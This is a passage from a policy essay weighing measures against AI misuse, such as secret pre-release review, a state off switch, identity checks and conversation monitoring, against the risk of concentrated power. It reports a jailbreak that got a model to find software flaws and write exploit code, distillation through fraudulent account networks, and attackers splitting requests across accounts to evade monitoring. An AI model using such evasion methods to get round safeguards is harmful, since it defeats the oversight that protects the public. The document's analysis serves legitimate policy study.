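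Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, some conservative and some progressive, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret, but warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let them capture their regulator. Outsiders can't check whether this is happening. Even so, the secrecy gives the companies that previewed the framework an advantage, because they can plan a release around the review while newcomers have to guess what it involves.

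At the August meeting, officials also told the companies that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, including those of Chinese rivals, The Straits Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. To someone who fears misuse, this looks backwards, because open-weight models can't be withdrawn once they are released, while the models subject to review can.

The exemption weakens security less than that suggests. The framework is voluntary, and a Chinese company was never likely to give the NSA an unreleased model. US testers can also examine open models outside the framework, as they did with Kimi K3 in July. The larger loss is that American developers of open models might have agreed to a review that warned officials of a dangerous capability before publication. A developer could also avoid review by publishing a model it would otherwise have kept closed, although few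 companies would give away their most valuable product for that reason.

People who fear concentrated power have more reason to welcome the exemption. It keeps a secret process from becoming a veto over what developers may publish, and it preserves a supply of models that officials can't later take away. But because open developers are absent from the talks, officials and the largest companies set the rules for closed models and choose the trusted partners.

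#### What has changed since September

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for information about the framework. It argues that the government could use the process to influence which models companies release and who may use them, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. A White House spokesperson responded that the government would not broadcast material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

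On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page text of the framework among them. The government withheld that text partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's answer. Protect Democracy had also asked for documents naming the trusted partners and stating the legal authority for the framework. The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

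TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* reports an unconfirmed allegation that OpenAI privately agreed to limit its most advanced models to partners chosen by the government. If the allegation is true, officials have already moved from helping to select users to selecting them. The withheld records might show whether it is true.

The government's testing centre, until recently called CAISI, has become less independent. In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Independent en Español). The centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some people think being closer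 to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. It would also make it easier for the president's staff to suppress an inconvenient test result, and without publication nobody outside would know.

New initiatives have done little to open up the process. On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls and outside audits. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and report on AI's risks within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 4 November one of the force's leaders promised to set out, within a week or two, the existing laws that apply to AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A small developer would not learn from that list how the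 framework works or how to become a trusted partner.

Congress may yet write its own rules. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several proposals for the new session. One, from a group of business leaders, would give the government legal authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The government had already halted a model's deployment in June, without a law written for that purpose.

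### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the two models came out, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

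Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes what it calls the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law can treat a foreign employee's use of controlled technology inside the United States as an export. A company whose internal software automatically sent requests to Fable 5 therefore had to find every connection to the model and work out who might be using it.

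Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the Amazon report with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming work more often.

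On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models, computing power for government research, and misuse reports before publication. Some of these promises extended work that had begun before the suspension.

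Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play down the jailbreak. The government has not published its evidence. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The quick reversal is consistent with the company's claim that the danger was small, but also with the government ending the suspension once it had obtained concessions.

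### What an off switch is worth

The developer of a closed model has to obey the government of the country where it operates, so one letter was enough to cut off customers around the world. Officials didn't have to find the users or search their computers. A government could use the same method to cut off a political movement's AI tools, and it wouldn't have to mention the movement if it could cite a fault in the model.

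Less than four months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Stimson Center says this dispute made it reasonable to worry that officials would use safety measures to discipline uncooperative companies. The evidence of such a motive in June is circumstantial, since Amazon's report gave officials a genuine reason to look into the model. But because the letter gives no details, it is impossible to tell whether the decision was a hasty safety measure or a punishment.

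Shutting off a closed model reduces misuse only if the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. In June it apparently did not, because a criminal could have found the same vulnerabilities with a Chinese model, which no US directive could reach. The order cost Glasswing partners access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though it did not affect Anthropic's older models. Foreign governments also learned that Washington could cut off their hospitals' and banks' access, and some may now prefer Chinese models.

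A more serious jailbreak would make the switch far more valuable. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that scored high on all four would justify an immediate shutdown. The Amazon technique would have scored low on at least added capability. A government could adopt such a scale as its legal standard, but it would need its own experts to apply it because the companies would otherwise be rating their own products.

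Even then, the developer also has an off switch, so the state's switch adds protection only when the developer refuses to act or acts too slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all misuse risk comes from severe jailbreaks of closed models, and that developers would deal with nine out of ten of them in time. The state's switch can then remove at most a tenth of that half, so m is 5 per cent. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, provided a statute sets out a transparent and fair process for using it.

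### Scoring gated access

A gate reduces misuse in two ways. Attackers can't use the model while the gate is closed, and they can't later exploit the flaws that defenders repair during that time. Suppose a new model would account for 30 per cent of a year's misuse risk if its developer released it immediately. A two-month gate covers a sixth of the year, so it removes 5 of those 30 percentage points. If approved defenders protect 40 per cent of the likely targets and repair half of the dangerous flaws in them, they remove a fifth of the remaining 25 points, which is another 5. In total, m is 10 per cent of the year's misuse risk.

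If a government restricted access for six months, until open models caught up, denying access would remove 15 percentage points of risk and the same repairs would remove 3 more, so m would be 18 per cent. The table uses these figures with guessed values of c, and gives results in percentage points of risk removed.

| Measure | m | c | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
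| Company chooses users for two months, and they repair flaws | 10% | 3% | +0.27 | +0.01 |
| Company chooses users for two months, but they repair almost nothing | 5% | 3% | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Officials choose users by secret criteria for six months | 18% | 20% | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| State off switch, used only for severe jailbreaks | 5% | 5% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| State off switch, used as in June 2026 | 0 | 10% | −0.10 | −0.30 |

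Whether a short period of restricted access is worthwhile for someone who mainly fears concentrated power depends on how many of the flaws they find the approved users fix. If they fix enough, that person comes out slightly ahead. If they only collect findings, that person is being asked to accept a new gatekeeper in return for a two-month delay. The ledger's figures are therefore discouraging for open-source software, but Mozilla's result is encouraging for companies that can fix their own code.

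The person who mainly fears misuse prefers the longer, secret gate to the short one as long as the secret gate's c stays below 27 per cent. The other person would accept the secret gate only if its c were below 6 per cent, which is hard to believe when the criteria are secret. The government's use of the off switch in June was bad for both of them because it prevented almost no misuse.

All of these estimates concern cyberattacks, where a defender can repair a flaw in weeks. Defences against a new pathogen take years to build, so a two-month head start would achieve very little. Restrictions on access to models that can design pathogens would have to protect people mainly by keeping the capability from attackers, for years if necessary. Whoever ran the restrictions would have exclusive access throughout.

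## Deciding when customers must prove who they are

Restricting access to a dangerous model for years only works if applicants can't easily lie about who they are. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule is meant to catch such lies.

An identity rule can apply to companies that rent enough compute to train a powerful model, or to people who use someone else's model. A rule for large renters of compute might cover a few dozen firms, while a rule for users could cover hundreds of millions of people, so it could do much more both to catch criminals and to concentrate power.

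### Checking who rents computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government make cloud companies verify the identity of their largest AI customers. The threshold would start at about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so only a handful of models would have reached it in 2023. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into computing operations, so they already know how close each customer is to the threshold. They would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached it without completing the identity check.

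A customer near the threshold would have to name its directors, key staff and owners, and say what it wanted the chips for. For the key staff and owners, it would also have to give birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and identity numbers. The cloud company would keep these records and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile, for example by being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding or wanting far more computing than leading models need. The government could order the company to stop serving a customer that broke the rules. The requirements include a record of every refusal but no appeal process.

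The cloud company would not have to look at the customer's code or data. This protects privacy but makes it hard for the company to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, let alone what the model is for. The company learns who the customer is and how much they buy, but must rely on the customer's word for most other information.

A customer could also divide a project among several cloud companies so that none of them saw it reach the threshold. The companies could catch this by comparing customer lists, though antitrust law may restrict that. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two companies have in common. Dividing the project would also hamper training, which works best on a single, tightly connected cluster of chips.

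The scheme would miss many kinds of misuse, as Egan and Heim acknowledge. Some specialized models raise concerns about biological weapons without needing much compute. The proposal also doesn't address the compute used to run models after training, so it could miss a terrorist who downloads an open model instead of training one.

### What happened to the US rules

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a much broader rule in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little it bought, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The checks would have covered anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Cloud companies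 would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. If many hackers in one country were using US cloud services, the commerce secretary could have restricted or banned accounts from that country.

In an earlier consultation, some commenters warned that hackers could avoid identity checks and that honest foreign customers might move to foreign companies. ITIF, a technology think tank, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little evidence about the threat or how the rule would reduce it. The proposal appears never to have become final. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AI policy database AGORA, lists it as proposed but not enacted, though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025.

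The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, instead restricts remote access to advanced US chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best US chips had been renting them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

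Chip suppliers must obtain records of a data centre's own checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives suppliers a strong reason to drop any data centre that protects its customers' privacy.

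The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 750 of them would take about a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but only those from listed countries. It wouldn't cover a home-grown terrorist group or a criminal front company in an unlisted country. The rule may slow hostile states, but it does little about the small groups that most concern people who fear misuse.

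The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would let the Bureau regulate remote access to chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had lobbied for the bill, which has not become law. The Bureau issued the rule anyway, under its existing powers. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

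### Checking who uses a model

AI developers have introduced identity checks of their own. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Users must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Student cards, digital IDs and temporary paper documents don't count. Another company, Persona, runs the check.

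An Anthropic privacy policy that took effect in July also covers a template of the user's facial geometry. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the policy applied only to a small subset of users with flagged accounts, who could appeal by proving their identity instead of being suspended. The help page describes broader uses.

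Organisations that connect their own software to OpenAI's models must verify themselves with an identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026). OpenAI also uses software to guess which ChatGPT users are children. Adults mistaken for children can show an ID and take a selfie, and OpenAI learns only that they are adults. This protects privacy much better than handing over a passport, but it would not help anyone trace an attacker.

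A company that rents chips can work out in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, but a chatbot user can't know what will get an account flagged and may not find out why a check failed. In October 2026, users with Russian passports reported losing their Claude accounts immediately after verifying their identity, according to The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*. One said he lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Another, who seems to have been in Russia, where it isn't, said his appeal had failed. These reports are social media posts, and the reasons for the bans are unclear. A user who had been wrongly refused would struggle to prove it without knowing the reason.

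Even a very accurate check makes many mistakes when it covers everybody. If a service has 100 million users and its check wrongly rejects one honest person in a thousand, it locks out about 100,000 honest people. If the service checked just 50 large compute customers with the same error rate, the chance of wrongly rejecting any of them would be about 5 per cent, and an official could review each case by hand.

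### How 24,000 fraudulent accounts got through

In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' ordinary requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

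The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many variations of the same prompt. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

The figures come from a company that competes with all three developers and supports export controls on China. According to Just Security, OpenAI has made a similar complaint, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. The case also provides little evidence of how well a passport check would have worked, because news of Anthropic's passport policy came four months later.

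A passport check would probably hinder copying more than terrorism. Suppose it costs $100 to pass the check with a stolen or borrowed document. A network of 20,000 accounts would cost $2 million, plus the cost of replacing any that are banned. A terrorist needs only one account, and if he has no criminal record he can open it with his own passport. The check could help the police after an attack, and it might deter a terrorist who fears being traced, but it would do little to stop one who expects to die in the attack.

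The resellers most often gained access through accounts for education, security research and startups, and Anthropic has tightened verification for all three. Legitimate applicants from these groups will find it harder to get access, and they are often the small defenders that gated access already leaves out.

### What the banks' experience shows

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades. In the United States, they also had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985 and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, banks reported far more and customers became more evasive. Some split large sums to stay under the limit, which is now a crime, and others hid behind shell companies.

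Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Those totals include more than identity checks, and they don't measure how much criminal money the checks stopped or how many honest customers the banks turned away. So the banks' experience is good evidence that identity rules are expensive and lead to evasion, but it isn't enough to estimate m.

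Checking large compute customers should be easier than checking bank customers. There are few of them, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so the cloud company already knows a lot about the buyer. But cloud companies have no equivalent of the international body that sets common standards for banks, or of the network of 166 national intelligence units that exchange information.

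Checking the users of a model is harder. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the provider handles huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software, instead of a few identifiable customers with long contracts. A verified company may be passing on requests from thousands of people whom the model's developer has never checked.

Discovering misuse late also matters more with AI than in banking. A bank that discovers a launderer can often freeze his money, but an AI developer can't take back an answer it has already given. And if every developer refuses a user, he can still download an open model that is only months behind theirs.

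### How identity rules can concentrate power

A register of the largest compute customers shows a government who is building advanced AI. If the threshold is high, the register adds little to what is already public, since companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a model usually announce it. It could even reduce the risk of concentrated power by exposing a large project that someone wanted to hide. But a rule that covers only rented chips would apply to a startup that rents them and not to a technology giant that trains models in its own data centres. Egan and Heim leave open the possibility of covering company-owned data centres too, which would make the rule much fairer to new companies.

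The power to cut off customers is more dangerous than the register. A government in a dispute with a developer could order the developer's cloud provider to stop serving it, which might put the developer out of business before any court could act. The November rule gives officials similar discretion. They can notify an individual company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer or destination, WilmerHale explains. Officials also say that some of the rentals have been illegal since 2023, although the Bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its controls. Companies that relied on that advice now depend on officials choosing not to pursue them.

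Identity records also make it easier to exclude people by nationality. If Anthropic had had every user's passport on file in June, it could have cut off only foreigners from Fable 5 instead of everyone. With fewer American customers affected, the order might have lasted much longer. After the suspension, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality.

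Identity checks would also add to the risks Gladstein's dissident already faces with a closed model, because a company that has checked her passport can connect her protest plans to her legal name.

Many compliance costs are fixed, which favours large companies. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year takes 10 per cent of a cloud company's revenue if that revenue is $20 million, but 0.01 per cent if it is $20 billion. The November rule also favours American firms. It requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments there to companies based in the United States if the supplier reports them.

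Private companies can impose their own conditions, and data centre operators that depend on Nvidia's chips can't easily refuse the ones it sets. Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* in Tom's Hardware.

### Scoring the options

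If 6 per cent of misuse risk comes from people who would rent enough compute to train a dangerous model, and identity checks stop half of them, m is 3 per cent. If half of misuse risk involves closed models, and checking every user of those models removes a tenth of that, m is 5 per cent. Checking only users who want dangerous capabilities, such as help with virology or with exploiting software flaws, should prevent nearly as much misuse, because the people exempted pose little danger. Its m in the table is 4 per cent rather than 5 because some attackers will disguise their requests as harmless. These figures are invented, the values of c are guesses, and the results are in percentage points of risk removed.

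| Who has to prove their identity | m | c | Misuse 3%, concentration 1% | Misuse 1%, concentration 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renters of very large amounts of compute | 3% | 1% | +0.08 | 0 |
| Every user of a capable model | 5% | 10% | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Only users who want dangerous capabilities | 4% | 2% | +0.10 | −0.02 |

Someone who mainly fears misuse would favor checking every user's identity, while someone who mainly fears concentrated power would oppose it. But even the first person would gain more from either of the narrower rules. The universal check would become that person's first choice if it stopped a fifth of the misuse that runs through closed models instead of a tenth. That is unlikely while a rejected attacker can switch to an open model that is nearly as good.

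The compute rule does little harm but only modest good. It will do less good over time if developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a dangerous model that takes exactly the threshold amount to train today would take only an eighth of that in three years. To keep catching such models, the government would have to cut the threshold to an eighth, and the rule would then cover many more ordinary companies, which would raise c.

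## Deciding what to monitor and who sees the records

A terrorist who opens an account with his own passport can pass an identity check. To catch him, someone has to monitor how he uses the model. The model's developer can scan his conversations, a cloud company can track how much computing he uses, and in principle the chips could report what they are running. All three methods produce records that a government or a thief may want for other purposes.

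### What each layer can see

Developers see the most, because every request to a closed model reaches their servers as readable text, alongside the user's account details and earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company uses this material. Software scans what users write and how they behave. Some tools classify conversations by meaning, while others compare uploaded files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Trained staff then review each flagged account or conversation in context, and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

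Scanning can catch anyone who asks a closed model for help with a crime, from a romance scammer to someone trying to grow a virus, but not someone who runs an open model on their own machine. A careful attacker may also avoid detection by splitting a project into harmless-looking questions and spreading them over several accounts.

A cloud company that rents out chips could monitor its customers using the same billing records that Egan and Heim's identity scheme uses. The records could reveal an undeclared training run, or a gang running thousands of copies of an open model, but they wouldn't show whether those copies were writing fraudulent emails or answering customer complaints. A cloud company that hosts an open model can scan users' requests as a developer would.

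Large training runs are also becoming a less reliable sign of danger. Ansari explains that a model can gain capability after training if it makes many attempts at a problem or reasons for longer. A capability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation on each answer. Monitoring individual requests would help detect this, but it intrudes on users' privacy much more than recording a training run does. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use, and finds that commercial providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. None of the 20 is adequate against a technically advanced state that operates the model itself.

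The deepest layer is the hardware. *Attestation* is a cryptographically signed statement from a chip about its own condition or what it has run. It could show, for example, that the chip took part in a training run of a certain size. Some designs would also limit what the chip computes, for instance by slowing it down when its licence expires. A data centre's owner can falsify ordinary usage records, but attestation could reveal a large run that the owner wanted to hide. It would not cover older chips or a criminal's laptop.

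### What developers say they have caught

Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI shut down more than 40 networks that tried to misuse its models, according to KnowTechie's *OpenAI reveals how it’s battling scammers, spies, and sadbots*. The company said it looks for patterns of behaviour rather than single messages. Some Russian-speaking users, for example, asked for pieces of malware one at a time after ChatGPT refused direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Most of the offenders used AI to speed up familiar methods and gained no new offensive abilities.

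OpenAI's next report, in February 2026, described romance scammers and fake law firms. One scheme, apparently run from Cambodia, offered Indonesian men a fake dating service and may have been defrauding hundreds of victims a month, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026).

The same report described an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to polish status reports on the campaign. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort to silence critics involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Banning the account removed only one of the operation's tools. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that attackers may use different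 models at different stages of their work.

Monitoring therefore exposed a state's attempt at repression, which people who fear concentrated power should count in favour of monitoring. These reports mostly concern fraud, propaganda and ordinary hacking, so it is less clear how much they should reassure people who fear a catastrophe. The closest public evidence on catastrophic misuse is Anthropic's September disclosure about scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons. Companies also choose which cases to publish and can't count the attackers they missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from their reports.

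### When a company has to tell the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user in Canada, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged managers to call the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk, and the company only banned the account. On 10 February 2026 eight people died in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the police identified Van Rootselaar as the suspect.

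OpenAI later discovered that she had evaded the ban by opening a second account. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, OpenAI also said it would report the original messages under its current criteria, which allow for users who don't discuss the target, means or timing of an attack. The scanner had flagged the messages, so the failures were OpenAI's decision not to report them and a ban she could evade.

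British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026. Their case rests on a duty to warn police, which no court has applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have a strong reason to report more users even if legislators do nothing.

The United States and Canada already have a duty to report child sexual abuse material. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports to the US clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Automatic detection works fairly well for this duty, because the material is illegal and software can recognize copies of known files. But a violent conversation is usually legal, and whoever reads it has to guess what the user will do next.

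Canada's Bill C-34 would go further. The text published by the Parliament of Canada orders a new commission to issue guidelines on when chatbot and social media companies should notify the federal police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury, which sounds like a lower bar than OpenAI's standard of imminent and credible risk. The bill would not require companies to search for harmful content, although regulations could require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material.

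Companies that break the proposed law could face penalties of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, argues that unclear duties and large penalties will lead companies to monitor more conversations and pass more to the police. This prediction is reasonable, because a company that misses an attacker faces a lawsuit and a scandal, while an innocent user whom it reports may never find out.

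Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, objects that a conversation with a chatbot resembles a private message more than a public post. An earlier Canadian bill exempted private messages. Bill C-34 keeps an exemption for private messages on social media and other online services, but the exemption doesn't mention chatbots. Geist warns that a duty to identify dangerous users would bring monitoring into private exchanges. OpenAI already monitors conversations, so a reporting duty would change less there than he suggests. It would matter more to a company that wanted to offer a chatbot whose conversations nobody scans, because the company might no longer be able to do so safely.

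### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning an attack. Its scanner detects 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It will flag 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand points to an attacker.

If p is the share of users who are attackers, d the share of attackers whom the scanner detects, and f the share of innocent users whom it wrongly flags, then

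share of flags that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

In the example, p, the share of attackers, is one in a million. Detecting every attacker would catch only one more and would barely change the share of flags that are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate f would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

Human review can do some of that work. Suppose reviewers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people but also a tenth of the attackers. They pass on about 1,000 innocent people and 89 attackers, so only about one in 12 of the people they pass on is an attacker. A second investigation with the same error rates would leave 10 innocent people and 80 attackers. The service could then go to the police with some confidence, though it would have missed 20 of the 100 attackers. The second investigators also need new evidence, because they will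 probably repeat many of the first reviewers' mistakes if they read the same conversation.

At ten minutes a case, the first review would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. A company under pressure to cut costs could skip this review and automatically send every flag to the police, who would then have 100,000 names without knowing which 99 to visit first.

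OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. That is roughly one for every four million users, based on the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had a year earlier. OpenAI evidently discards nearly all of its flags before they reach the police. The public doesn't know how many of the people referred were dangerous. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on this work in early 2027, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

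False alarms can do lasting harm. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, recalls parents whom automatic systems reported for photographing a child in the bath, and innocent travellers who struggled to get off no-fly lists (CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026)). Fear of being reported could also stop people from asking for help. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). Many of these people write about death and weapons though they are not attackers, and some would write nothing if they expected the police to visit.

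### How the same records can be used against opponents

The scanner in the example does badly because terrorists are rare, but it would do better at finding political opponents, who are more common. If 1 million of the 100 million users belonged to a protest movement, and the scanner recognized them as accurately as it recognizes attackers, it would flag 990,000 members and 99,000 other people, so ten out of eleven flags would be correct. The errors also wouldn't matter much to a government that wanted to frighten people.

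Using the scanner against the movement would require a new definition of what to flag, and perhaps some retraining, but no new access to conversations. If the company had kept old conversations, officials could also search them for people who joined the movement before it was banned. This is a version of Bostrom's turnkey totalitarianism, except that companies have already built the apparatus for commercial and safety reasons. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Mike Zajko, a sociologist who studies internet policy, says AI companies already hold vast amounts of sensitive information and have great discretion over it. He says a duty to share it with the police amplifies the danger.

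Governments are asking for more of these records. OpenAI received 309 requests for user data in the second half of 2025, including 75 for the content of conversations. In the first half of 2026 it received 794, including 146 for content. The increase may reflect more users and more ordinary criminal cases, and the figures contain no sign of political abuse. The company doesn't always hand over data. In the second half of 2025 it disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests and one of ten emergency requests. But companies can protect users this way only as long as the law allows them to refuse requests.

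Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. Bill C-34 would forbid a social media company from telling a user that it had reported them to the police. A warning could help a suspect destroy evidence, which is a good reason for the ban, but the ban also prevents someone reported for a political opinion from challenging the report. Warrants and deadlines for deleting records can limit what officials see. Without such limits, the harm from monitoring depends largely on who is in government.

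### Whether chips should report on their owners

Chips that examined their own computations could monitor even privately run open models. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) rejects this idea, though he accepts that it would relieve open-model developers of a task they can't perform. He thinks the mechanism would be at the very least a government-mandated security vulnerability in every advanced AI chip, and at worst a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI computing on those chips. He also expects it to drive some users into an underground market and give rival countries another reason to build their own chips.

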